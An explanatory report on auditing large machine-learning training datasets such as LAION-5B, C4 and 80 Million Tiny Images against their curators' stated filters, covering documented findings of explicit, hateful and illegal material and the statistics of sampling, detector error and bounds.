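# Audits of training datasets against their curators' stated filtering criteria

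## What curators promise and what an audit compares

Machine-learning models learn from training datasets, which are collections of text, images or both that can contain billions of items. A dataset's curator is the person or group that assembles it and decides what it contains. Curators usually publish some account of their rules, such as that the dataset leaves out illegal images, that it holds only English text, or that a program dropped every page with an obscene word on it. An audit checks the contents of the dataset against that account. Outside researchers have audited a number of widely used datasets and found hateful, explicit, illegal, private and mislabelled material that the rules seemed to exclude. In some cases the curator had promised to keep that material out, while in others readers had only assumed so. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how the datasets are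 made and what their documentation covers.

### From crawl to release

The audits mostly concern web-scale datasets, which contain millions to billions of items that software collected automatically from the web. The usual raw source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages going back to 2008. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on some filtered version of the archive. The archive keeps growing, and the crawl released for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content.

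Selection begins before any filter runs. Staff told Baack that in August 2023 the crawler chose its pages from a database of about 25 billion addresses. It takes more pages from domains that many others link to, directly or in a few steps, and skips pages whose owners forbid crawling. The organisation's main crawl engineer calls the archive's share of the web "very, very small" and rejects the common claim that it contains the entire web.

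A curator then extracts the part of each page that the dataset needs. For a text dataset, this is the readable text, without menus and code. For an image-text dataset, it is the address of each image and its alt-text (text that the web page attaches to the image), which serves as the caption.

Filtering comes next. For text, Baack describes four techniques that curators typically combined as of early 2024:

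- A language detector keeps the pages in the wanted language.
- Simple rules and blocklists (lists of words or web addresses) remove whole pages or single lines, for instance any page that contains a listed word.
- A classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category, keeps pages that resemble a reference collection the curator considers good.
- Deduplication removes exact copies and sometimes near copies.

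The research group EleutherAI made Pile-CC in 2020. It did its own text extraction from archived web pages, removed everything that was not English, and trained a classifier on pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. The classifier discarded pages that scored below a threshold, which EleutherAI chose to get the dataset size it needed rather than to meet a set standard of quality.

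Common Crawl lists other curators' selections from its archive, including Google's C4 (2019), the Technology Innovation Institute's RefinedWeb (2023) and Hugging Face's FineWeb (2024). Most model developers in Baack's review used a filtered version that someone else had published, so one curator's filter, and anything it misses, can affect many models.

Release is the last step, and the form of the release affects what an auditor can later inspect. Text datasets generally contain the text itself. LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs that the German nonprofit LAION released in March 2022, contains captions and the images' web addresses, so anyone who wants the images has to download them. Some images disappear from the web over time, a loss known as link rot.

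These datasets are too large for anyone to review in full. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp calculated that looking at each image in LAION-5B for one second would take a person 781 years at eight hours a day, five days a week. For LAION-400M, its smaller 2021 predecessor, the curators labelled 3,456 of 413 million pairs by hand, or about one in 120,000. Programs selected everything else in these datasets by checking whether a score met a threshold.

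### What a datasheet asks

Outsiders learn about most of this only from what the curator writes down. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), first circulated as a draft in March 2018, proposed a standard form in which the curator answers questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The form is modeled on the datasheets that accompany electronic components and list their operating characteristics and test results.

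Several of the questions concern filtering. The curator should say whether the data, "if viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening", whether it is confidential or sensitive, and whether it can identify individuals. Under preprocessing, the curator should describe any cleaning, including the "removal of instances", and say whether the raw data still exists and whether the filtering software is available. Those last two answers matter because an auditor with both the raw data and the software can run the filter again. The preprocessing questions don't cover how much unwanted material the filter let through.

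Curators fill in datasheets themselves, and Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". After feedback from outside lawyers, they also replaced questions that asked directly about compliance with regulations with factual questions that do not require a legal judgement from the curator. A datasheet can therefore be complete without indicating whether the curator believes the contents are lawful.

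### Aim, procedure and contents

Judging whether a dataset breaks its own rules requires separating three things: what the curator says the dataset should or should not contain (the stated aim), the filtering steps the curator describes (the stated procedure), and what users get (the released contents). These categories are this report's own and are not standard in the field. Curators often combine the aim and procedure in one sentence.

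Suppose a curator writes that a dataset should be free of hate speech and that a program removed every page containing a word from a published blocklist. If an auditor finds a page with a listed word, the contents contradict the stated procedure, because the filter did not run as described. A racist page that uses none of the listed words contradicts only the stated aim, since the filter may have run as described and not been enough.

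If the curator did not apply the filter as documented, the documentation has misled anyone who relied on it, and running the filter properly would fix the dataset. If the curator applied the filter but it did not achieve its aim, the documentation may still be accurate. Running the same filter again would change nothing, so the curator needs a better filter or a more modest aim. Unpleasant material that the curator never undertook to exclude contradicts neither the documented filter nor its aim.

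### LAION-5B

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe a pipeline that starts with Common Crawl's metadata files. They extracted every image tag that had alt-text, ran a language detector over the text, and downloaded the images. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with images that looked malicious, too large or redundant.

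LAION did most of its filtering with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. If the image's embedding is *u* and the text's is *v*, the CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them, *u·v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖). A higher score indicates a closer match between image and caption, as measured by the model. LAION discarded English pairs scoring below 0.28 and all others scoring below 0.26, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. Buschek and Thorp found that raising the thresholds by only 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs.

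The CLIP threshold only tests whether text and image match, though a reader could easily take "CLIP-filtered" in the paper's abstract to mean that somebody had cleaned the data. A pornographic photograph with an accurate pornographic caption passes, probably by a wide margin. An English pair with a recorded score of 0.20 would contradict the stated procedure. But a pair can follow the procedure and still fall short of the aim of pairing images with text that describes them, for example if it scores 0.30 and its caption is a string of shop keywords. Such pairs are to be expected, since Buschek and Thorp observe that alt-text mostly records what site owners want search engines to see.

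For offensive material the curators made a deliberate choice, which the paper states plainly. They refrained from removing it and tagged it instead, so that researchers could study it and each user could decide what to include. One classifier scores every image for NSFW content ("not safe for work", a label for sexually explicit or otherwise graphic material), and a second one, Q16, looks for other inappropriate content such as violence and degradation. The NSFW classifier flagged about 3% of the images, which comes to roughly 175 million. The datasheet in the paper's appendix says outright that the dataset has instances of "sexually explicit, racist, abusive" content. (On filtering, the same datasheet first denies any preprocessing and then mentions removals, the sort of slip that audits of documentation look for.)

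Ordinary pornography in LAION-5B does not break the curators' promises, because they had counted it and announced that it was there. Buschek and Thorp call the decision to leave it in a convenient way to avoid responsibility, since it leaves the problem to someone further down the line. They also point out that the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were both trained in part on LAION-5B, although its makers had advised against using it in finished products. This is a serious objection to the curators' aim, but it does not show that the dataset departs from its description.

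The paper warns users not to rely on the tags to create a "truly safe" subset. Beaumont (2022) gives a similar warning in the release announcement, *LAION-5B*, but later states that the tags "filter out almost all the unsafe results". The paper's appendix repeats this claim, which an audit could fairly test.

Illegal content got another treatment. Schuhmann and colleagues write that they used CLIP embeddings to filter it out, and give the step a single sentence in their section on safety. Beaumont's version says that they did so "to the possible extent". A much fuller description exists for the predecessor, LAION-400M. In Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, the steps run as follows:

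1. The program compares each image's embedding with those of a list of category words, some of them sexual. If the two closest words are both sexual it tags the pair "NSFW", if one of them is, "UNSURE", and otherwise "UNLIKELY".
2. Among the pairs with an "NSFW" or "UNSURE" tag, it drops those whose caption contains a word related to children or teenagers.
3. It compares the image with category texts about minors, and drops the pair if one of these comes out closest or second closest.
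4. It repeats the check with words for animals.

Schuhmann reports that inspection of the discarded pairs found many harmless ones, and takes this as a sign that the filter was conservative. This suggests that the filter removed too much of some kinds of content. Any harmful pairs it missed would be among those it kept, so inspecting the discarded pairs could not reveal them.

In December 2023, a Stanford researcher reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries. LAION (2023) responded by referring readers to this 2021 description and declaring a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content". That is the clearest statement of the aim, but it came 21 months after the release. The paper's own sentence shows that the curators meant to keep illegal images out, so links to such images contradict the stated aim. It is harder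 to tell whether they also contradict the stated procedure. LAION (2024) later conceded that some links had "slipped through our filters", implying that the filters ran but missed them. This is plausible for a method that works by resemblance to a few words, but it is the curator's own account. Outsiders cannot rerun the filter on the original candidates because, according to the datasheet, LAION did not save the raw data.

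Stated aims also change between versions of a dataset. In August 2024 LAION published a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in two editions. The "research" edition keeps much of the explicit material, while the "research-safe" edition uses a stricter threshold meant to remove most NSFW images. A large remaining share of pornography would violate the stated aims of the research-safe edition but not those of the original 2022 dataset.

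### Common Crawl's hands-off policy

Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in and, unlike LAION, doesn't promise to tag it. Its director told Baack that it keeps these pages because a researcher measuring how common hate speech is in some country needs them. The director said classifying content is "sort of up to the downstream user". Staff step in by hand only for spam, mainly because networks of linked junk pages can trap the crawler.

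Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit content in Common Crawl, even after filtering. This is a valuable warning to people who train models on the archive, but it doesn't show a discrepancy with the curator's aim, because Common Crawl never set out to exclude such pages. The same pages could contradict the stated aim of a dataset derived from the archive if whoever filtered that dataset had promised to remove hateful text.

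In 2025 Common Crawl published annotations from IBM's GneissWeb project to help users sort pages by quality and by topics such as medicine and education. Users decide whether and how to apply them.

### What auditors have checked

Hateful and explicit content is the most obvious criterion, but curators and auditors may define it differently. Baack found that the popular filters for Common Crawl mainly target pornography and boilerplate such as menu items, which leaves much other objectionable text in the data. Illegal content is more clearly defined, at least within one country, but an auditor cannot lawfully open suspected CSAM to check whether a filter missed it.

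Privacy criteria are often weak or absent. In its 2022 datasheet for LAION-5B, LAION acknowledges that face recognition or the accompanying text may identify people, and assumes that whatever was openly available online "was intended to be shared freely". When Human Rights Watch reported 399 links that potentially exposed private information about children, LAION confirmed only some of them but removed them all. The removal was consistent with the datasheet, in which LAION offered to remove specific links on request but did not promise to keep such material out.

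Language labels are easier to test. LAION-5B's language detector marked 34 million captions as Luxembourgish, a language with some 300,000 speakers. Buschek and Thorp checked a set of these captions and found that most were in English or a third language. The detector appears to have run but mislabeled most of the captions they checked.

LAION released its list of links and captions under a permissive Creative Commons licence, which can be misread as permission to use the images. The licence covers only the list, and the images stayed under their owners' copyright. Common Crawl says that it complies with removal requests, but it does less than a publisher might reasonably expect. In *Setting the Record Straight*, its executive director, Skrenta (2025), explained that staff cannot edit archive files after publication without breaking them, so they hide the affected addresses from the public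 search tools and leave them out of later crawls. By this account, the pages remain in the older files. Search Engine Land reported that Digital Content Next, a trade group of large publishers, sent a cease-and-desist letter saying that Common Crawl had in some cases told publishers it was complying and only later cited costs and delays that prevented full removal. Skrenta denies that anyone misled publishers.

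Helpfulness and harmlessness are criteria for the smaller datasets that developers use after the main training to shape how a model responds. People compare several answers to the same request and mark which is better. The curator may then describe the preferred answers as more helpful or less harmful, and an auditor can read the compared answers and judge whether that description is accurate.

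## What an audit can prove: sampling, search and detector error

These datasets are so large that auditors usually infer their results from part of the data, or from the output of a detector that makes mistakes. Short calculations show what such inferences can prove. Several come from medicine, where doctors also use imperfect tests to look for rare conditions.

### What a good filter leaves behind

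Suppose a collection has *N* items before filtering, and a share *p* of them break the curator's rule. That share is the prevalence. A filter's recall, *r*, is the share of those unwanted items that it catches. The filter therefore leaves

*N* × *p* × (1 − *r*)

unwanted items in the dataset. If five billion images have a prevalence of 0.1%, five million of them break the rule. A filter with 99% recall removes 4,950,000 and leaves 50,000. The curator can truthfully report that the filter catches 99% of violations, and an auditor can truthfully report tens of thousands of them in the released data. To get the expected number below one, the filter would need a recall above 99.99998%.

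The curators of DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 set of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, used a face detector so that the download script could blur people's faces. They put the detector's recall at 90.53%. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) estimated from a random sample that the detector had missed faces in at least 100 million images.

Curators often publish a filter's accuracy instead of its recall. According to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), LAION reported an accuracy of 0.961 for its NSFW classifier on 3,000 hand-labelled samples. Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly. If 3% of a test set is explicit, a program that never flags anything is 97% accurate but has a recall of zero. The leftover formula uses recall, which can't be calculated from accuracy alone.

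Removing every image that any of several detectors flags raises recall. *MONET* (2026), an open image dataset, used three NSFW detectors this way, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. If two detectors each have 90% recall and their misses are independent, only 10% × 10% = 1% of unwanted images get past both. If they miss the same images, 10% still get through. Real pairs presumably fall somewhere in between, and measuring where requires a labelled test set.

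### What an empty random sample rules out

In a simple random sample every item has the same chance of selection. If the prevalence is *p*, one randomly chosen item is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest prevalence that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
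*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is the "rule of three": if *n* random items show no violation, the 95% upper limit on prevalence is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The 3 depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating counts in large document collections, uses 90%, which gives a limit of about 2.3/*n*.

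If an auditor checks 3,000 random items from a dataset of five billion and finds no violations, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows five million violations. After the filter in the earlier example has run, the prevalence is about 0.001%. An auditor would then need about 300,000 random items for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 50,000 remaining violations.

Some material is far rarer than that. The Stanford researcher reported 1,008 links to suspected CSAM among LAION-5B's 5.85 billion items, or about 1.7 in every 10 million. By the same rule, a random sample would need 3 / 0.00000017, or roughly 17 million items, to have a 95% chance of containing at least one such link. A sample of 100,000 would have a 1.7% chance. At one image per second, 40 hours a week, one person would need over two years to review 17 million images.

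Measuring a rate takes a larger sample than finding a single case. With *k* violations in a random sample, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√*k* times the estimate. A margin of 20% of the estimate requires about 96 violations, and at the rate just given, finding that many would take a sample of around 560 million items.

The rule of three also assumes that the checker recognises every violation in the sample. If the checker catches only a share *r*, finding no violations limits *p* × *r* to 3/*n*, so the limit on *p* rises to 3/(*n* × *r*). At 50% recall, finding none in those 3,000 items supports a limit of only 0.2%. Missing items also weaken the result. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample of CommonPool in April 2025, 21.4% of the image links failed, and inspecting the other images cannot put a limit on the share of violations among the missing ones.

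Auditors can sample more efficiently by giving suspicious items a higher chance of selection, provided they know each item's chance and correct for it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest uses this method to measure the share of its users' views that go to content violating its policies. A model gives each item a risk score, and the system selects high-scoring items more often, then weights each selected item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose an auditor checks one in 10 of a dataset's riskiest images and one in 1,000 of the rest, and finds 50 violations in the first group and one in the second. The estimated total is 50 × 10 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,500 violations.

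At Pinterest, weighting by risk raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. The example also shows the danger of such weighting, since one violation found among the low-risk images accounts for two thirds of the total. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting in proportion to the risk score narrowed the margin of error by 46%, but weighting by the score's fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as it was with proportional weighting.

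### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Since reading millions of items is rarely practical, auditors often run a classifier over the data and count what it flags. The classifier misses some violations and also flags some clean items. Its false positive rate, *f*, is the share of clean items that it flags. The flagged rate, *q*, therefore has two parts:

*q* = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

With a prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, a million items divide up like this:

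| | Violations | Clean items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged items are real violations, so the detector's precision is about 8%. An auditor who treated every flag as a violation would report a prevalence of 1.09%, almost eleven times the true figure.

Better recall would hardly improve precision. Even a detector that caught all 1,000 violations would have a precision of only 9%, because clean items far outnumber violations. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead raises precision to 47%. Dobi and colleagues make the same calculation for rare policy violations, so they tune their labelling model mainly to avoid false positives.

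An auditor who knows *r* and *f* can work back from the flagged rate to the prevalence. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

*q* = *f* + *p* × (*r* − *f*)

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, the correct rate of 0.1%.

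The correction depends on accurate error rates, and for rare material it is very sensitive to the false positive rate, *f*. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1% and the true *f* is 1%. If the auditor's test put *f* at 0.9%, the formula would return a prevalence of 0.21%, about double the true value. If the test put it at 1.1%, the formula would return an impossible value slightly below zero. Estimating a 1% false positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 clean items with reliable labels. Errors in recall matter less at this prevalence. An auditor who assumes 90% recall when the detector really catches 60% would get 0.07% instead of 0.1%.

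*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for test errors lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the corrected figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One reason for the large standard error is that the false positive rate came from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

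*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when recall is not much higher than the false positive rate, because the denominator is then close to zero. If the two rates are equal, the detector flags the same share of violations as of clean items, so its flagged rate is the same whatever the prevalence.

Edwards and colleagues think the largest barrier to using the method may be the lack of suitable error rates. The rates must hold for the audited data, because a classifier that does well on a clean benchmark may do worse on blurry thumbnails or on captions in a language that was rare in its training data. Labeling a random subset of the audited dataset is the safest way to get these rates, but when violations are rare, the subset may contain hardly any positive cases for measuring recall.

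At extremely low prevalence, most of a detector's positives can be false even if it has no recorded false alarms. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a screening test for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps one newborn in 250,000. The test had come back negative for 13,000 babies before it flagged one. By the rule of three, its false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 3 in 13,000, so the chance that the flagged baby was ill could be anywhere from 100% to 1.7%. Follow-up tests showed that she did not have the disorder. A detector with that upper false positive rate would flag some 1.35 million clean items in LAION-5B, compared with the 1,008 links reported in that dataset.

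### Lower and upper bounds

An auditor who has confirmed 900 violations knows that the dataset has at least 900. This lower bound holds however the auditor found them, so it requires no random sample or estimate of recall. But the auditor must confirm each violation, because raw flags may be mostly false. Hong and colleagues found that many automated flags for personal data in CommonPool were wrong, so they counted only items they had confirmed by eye and presented their totals as lower bounds.

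One confirmed case refutes a claim that a dataset contains no material of a given kind, but refuting a claim about a rate is harder. The curators of LAION-400M had put its share of NSFW images below 1%. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed ordinary words into the dataset's search tool and got pornography back, which proves that the dataset contained it. They recognised that the search tool might explain how often pornography came up, and they also counted matching words in the captions and web addresses. Of 34,516 image-text pairs with "Desi" in the caption, 34% also had a word from a short list of mostly sexual terms. That is a bad result for anyone using the dataset to represent South Asian people, but those 11,782 pairs make up only 0.003% of the dataset. Disproving the 1% claim would take more than four million confirmed pairs, or a random sample.

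An upper bound requires some knowledge of what the auditor missed. A random sample provides that knowledge through the rule of three. A detector can also provide it if its recall is known. For example, 900 confirmed finds at 90% recall imply a total of about 1,000 violations. If the auditor can only be sure that recall is at least 60%, the total could be as high as about 1,500. When recall is very low, the flagged rate can be far from the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge that caught roughly a fifth of the faults in conversations with AI agents. By the paper's rough calculation, if such a judge flags one case in ten, the true rate is between 29% and 56%. In one batch, the judge in the paper flagged nothing, and the Rogan-Gladen correction cannot recover a true rate from that result.

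A figure can also be an upper bound for one group of items but not for a larger one. In 2024 LAION compared LAION-5B with its partners' lists of known abuse material, found 2,236 matches and called this a "strict upper bound". That is reasonable for material the partners already knew about, since some of the links were probably dead. LAION also said the figure refuted claims that the dataset had many thousands of such links. But the lists could not include images that nobody had yet reported to the partners, so the number of matches is not an upper bound on the total.

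A targeted search that finds no violations is weak evidence that a dataset is clean. In a recent example, *MONET*'s curators took a small set of known NSFW images and inspected the 100 images in their filtered pool that most resembled them. They found nothing harmful and concluded that this supported their filters' effectiveness. It does to some extent, because if the filters had failed completely, the closest matches to pornography would probably have been pornographic. But the search puts no limit on how many NSFW images remain among the 118.6 million in the pool. Even 100 clean images drawn at random would have allowed a prevalence of up to 3%, or about 3.6 million images.

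A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that no violations remain if it was likely to find any that did. If *s* is the chance that it would have found something, an empty result multiplies the odds that violations remain by 1 − *s*. Starting from even odds, the probability that violations remain falls to about 5% if *s* is 95%, but only to 44% if *s* is 20%. An auditor can calculate *s* for a random sample at any given prevalence, but usually has to guess it for a targeted search. In a targeted search, *s* may be low for the items that matter, because auditors tend to look for the same things as the filter did. If a curator has removed every page with a word on a blocklist, an auditor who searches for those words will find nothing, however much hateful text remains in other words.

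## Searching a dataset and reading what comes back

Many of the best-known findings about training data came from auditors who searched a dataset for a word and judged the results by eye. Auditors have also searched by label, similarity, website and exact wording. All of these searches can prove that something is present, but only some indicate roughly how much of it there is.

### The labels of 80 Million Tiny Images

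80 Million Tiny Images is a set of 79,302,017 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, that Torralba, Fergus and Freeman collected at MIT for work on object recognition. As they describe in *80 million tiny images*, they ran every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a lexical database of English, through seven image search engines. They kept up to 3,000 pictures per noun and used the noun as the label. They removed only repeats within a noun and pictures of a single flat colour. The searches returned pictures for 75,062 nouns. They acknowledge that a picture often has nothing to do with its label, and that the dataset is too large for the usual cleaning methods. The collection procedure has no step for offensive words or images.

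WordNet, like other large dictionaries, includes slurs. In *Large image datasets* (June 2020), Prabhu and Birhane looked up some of them among the labels, counted the pictures under each and printed samples. Nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the N-word, according to VentureBeat, while the average noun had 1,056. Other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester".

Because every picture has a label, this kind of lookup gives an exact count, which for that one slur is about 0.0025% of the dataset. The count leaves out offensive pictures labeled with harmless nouns. VentureBeat and *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) both report that Tiny Images also contained photographs taken up women's skirts. Prabhu and Birhane's abstract describes such photographs in ImageNet, a different dataset and the paper's main subject.

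The curators withdrew the dataset on 29 June 2020, after the news site The Register had alerted MIT. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic* (2020) reprints their statement. They apologised and explained that the offensive labels came from an automated procedure that relied on nouns from WordNet. Manual inspection could not guarantee the removal of every offensive image, because there were 80 million images and many were too small for people to recognise. They asked users to delete their copies.

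This is a good reason why the curators couldn't clean the pictures, but it doesn't explain why they didn't clean the labels. Someone reading one noun per second could read all 75,062 in 21 hours. ImageNet also takes its categories from WordNet, and its curators reviewed theirs in 2019 and found that 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people were potentially offensive. VentureBeat reports that Prabhu and Birhane had suggested a similar review for Tiny Images before its curators took it down.

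The curators' stated procedure was to use every noun, and it worked as described, so the slurs did not contradict anything they had promised. The curators did not write that prejudicial images run "counter to the values that we strive to uphold" until their withdrawal letter. (The letter, as Fox News reported it, gives the number of nouns as 53,464, which does not match the paper.) Anyone who thought the dataset was free of slurs had assumed it, perhaps because other researchers had cited the dataset more than 1,700 times.

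Withdrawal had a limited effect. Birhane and colleagues cite a study of three retracted image datasets, including Tiny Images, which found that copies stayed widely available and that researchers used the datasets hundreds of times in papers published months later.

### LAION-400M's search page

LAION-400M had more filtering than Tiny Images. Its curators required a CLIP score of at least 0.3, tagged suspected NSFW images and removed pairs that their program classified as illegal. They also put up a public search page. Users soon complained that ordinary queries brought up pornography, and Birhane and colleagues tested this on the version of the page online on 12 September 2021.

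The page displays the images whose CLIP embeddings are closest to the query's. Their captions do not have to contain the query, and the page returns images even when none match it well.

Queries as plain as "big", "small", "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) all returned images from pornographic websites. Some depicted rape, and some were doctored pictures of female celebrities. Other queries returned stereotypes. *Crawl the Web, Absorb the Bias*, a summary of the audit, mentions that "CEO" returned only men and that "terrorist" returned Middle Eastern men but nobody in Ku Klux Klan clothing. None of these results contradicts a stated filter, because LAION had not promised to remove stereotypes and had tagged pornography rather than deleting it. They could only contradict the curators' estimate that less than 1% of the images were NSFW.

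Search results are nearly useless for estimating how much of a dataset is pornographic. Fifty pornographic images among 414 million are enough to fill a results page that holds 50. The results also reflect CLIP's own associations. In OpenAI's tests, CLIP put about 14% of images of Black people into categories such as "gorilla" or "criminal". When a search for "Nigerian" returns pornography, the dataset's captions may connect the two, or CLIP may have learned the connection from other web pages. The audit describes the share of NSFW results as "significantly high" but doesn't give the number of queries tried or images inspected.

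The audit's counts of words in captions and web addresses don't depend on CLIP. Besides the 34% for "Desi", Birhane and colleagues found a listed term in 28% of the 37,769 pairs with "Latina" in the caption and in 16% of the 16,766 pairs with "Nun". But the list of terms includes "hot", and the paper describes the check as a simple string match. Unless the code looked only for whole words, "hot" would also match "photo" and "hotel", and image addresses very often contain "photo".

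LAION had called its NSFW tag conservative, meaning that it accepted more false alarms in order to miss less NSFW content. Yet of the 11,782 "Desi" pairs with a listed term, 9,327 had the tag "UNLIKELY". Birhane and colleagues treat this as a sign that the tag is unreliable. They are right if most of those pairs are pornographic, but if many of them matched on "photo", the tag was correct and the word list was wrong. Opening a few hundred of the pairs at random would have shown which was the case.

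The auditors report that sorting through the results gave them nausea and headaches, and they worked away from their offices so that colleagues would not see the images.

They asked LAION to restrict the dataset's licence to non-commercial research, not to withdraw it. They thought closing a dataset after an audit did little about the underlying problem, and they praised LAION for letting outsiders examine the data. Six months later, LAION released LAION-5B, again under a permissive licence. It came from the same source by a similar method, and the curators' own classifier flagged about 3% of it, so the earlier figure of under 1% was probably too low.

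### Why an abusive caption can pass

The audit also tested whether CLIP's filter favours offensive captions. Birhane and colleagues wrote two captions for a well-known photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, while a caption that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. At LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3, the filter would drop the accurate caption and keep the demeaning one. They repeated the test with Barack Obama's official portrait. A caption calling him a former president scored below 0.3, and one calling him an illegal president born in Kenya scored above.

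CLIP learned from web pages which words tend to appear with which pictures. If people often post a false or insulting phrase next to a certain kind of picture, CLIP gives the phrase a high score with such pictures. The score doesn't measure truth or decency, so a curator who raises the threshold to get better matches will not remove these captions.

The Collins example is ambiguous because the second caption also describes more of the picture. It mentions her smile and her orange suit, and CLIP may have scored the caption higher for those details rather than for the word "housewife". A fairer test would have changed only that word. The auditors also wrote the captions themselves, so the test shows what the filter would let through, not that these pairs are in LAION-400M.

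They did find real pairs with a related fault, in which an ordinary picture had a caption that partly described it but also contained offensive terms. An image classifier does not flag such a picture, and the accurate part of the caption can keep the CLIP score above the threshold. They suggest screening images and captions separately as well as together. Google's curators had done this for an earlier dataset, Conceptual Captions, by running pornography and profanity detectors on both. The CLIP threshold also removed good material, since several accurate captions in OpenAI's demonstration of CLIP score below 0.3.

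### Websites and words in C4

Google made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, by filtering a single snapshot of Common Crawl. One filter dropped every page whose text contained a word from a public list of obscenities. Google does not offer C4 for download, so the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, recreated it. In April 2023 the *Washington Post* analysed the recreated version in the article "Inside the secret list of websites".

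Two of the newspaper's journalists, Szu Yu Chen and Kevin Schaul, describe the work in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*. They began with the 1,000 largest websites, but these held only 8% of the text. The institute then extracted all 15.7 million domains. The reporters merged mobile and foreign-language versions of the same site and ranked the sites by number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model splits text into. A web-analytics firm's categories covered about two thirds of the sites. Many of the rest were no longer online.

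Google's patent search was the largest source, with 0.46% of all tokens, followed by Wikipedia with 0.19%, according to Gizmodo. The Russian state outlet RT and the far-right site Breitbart were in the top 200. Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, ranked 27,505th, and Kiwi Farms, known for harassment campaigns, supplied 0.00004% of the tokens.

These figures do not support Gizmodo's conclusion that C4 "mostly relied on some heinous sources". Kiwi Farms supplied some 60,000 of C4's roughly 156 billion tokens. The programmer Simon Willison found his own blog in 106,649th place with 189,767 tokens (Willison, 2023), about three times as many as Kiwi Farms. Stormfront ranked higher than the blog, so it supplied more text, but it may still be a tiny part of the whole.

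Since the ranking covers every site, it gives true shares, which the LAION search page could not. But the shares are calculated by website, so an abusive comment on a respectable site counts towards that site's share. Stormfront's presence probably didn't break a rule, because the obscenity filter looked for words rather than sites, although the word "clean" in the dataset's name suggests that such sites had been removed.

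The reporters also used the institute's full-text search and got 72,000 hits for "swastika". This finding is more serious because "swastika" is on the English obscenity list, so there should have been no hits if the filter had run as described. However, the institute had published several versions of C4, including one without the obscenity filter. The hits contradict Google's stated procedure only if the search covered the filtered version, and even then they could reflect a fault in the institute's recreation of the dataset. Many of the hits may come from harmless pages, such as histories of the Second World War.

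The reporters also spent days checking website names that contained slurs, obscenities and references to pornography. A filter that checks only the text of a page would miss a word in the page's address.

Researchers still search datasets by website. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that pages from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin sites, have a significant presence in Common Crawl. It cautions that this does not mean any particular model was trained on them, because developers filter and deduplicate the archive first. The pages' presence does not breach Common Crawl's hands-off policy either.

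### A full-text index of FineWeb

The Post depended on a search service that the Allen Institute ran. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, explain how to build one for newer datasets. They indexed parts of FineWeb-2, a multilingual web-text dataset, using a version that the SwissAI project had filtered further to train its language model.

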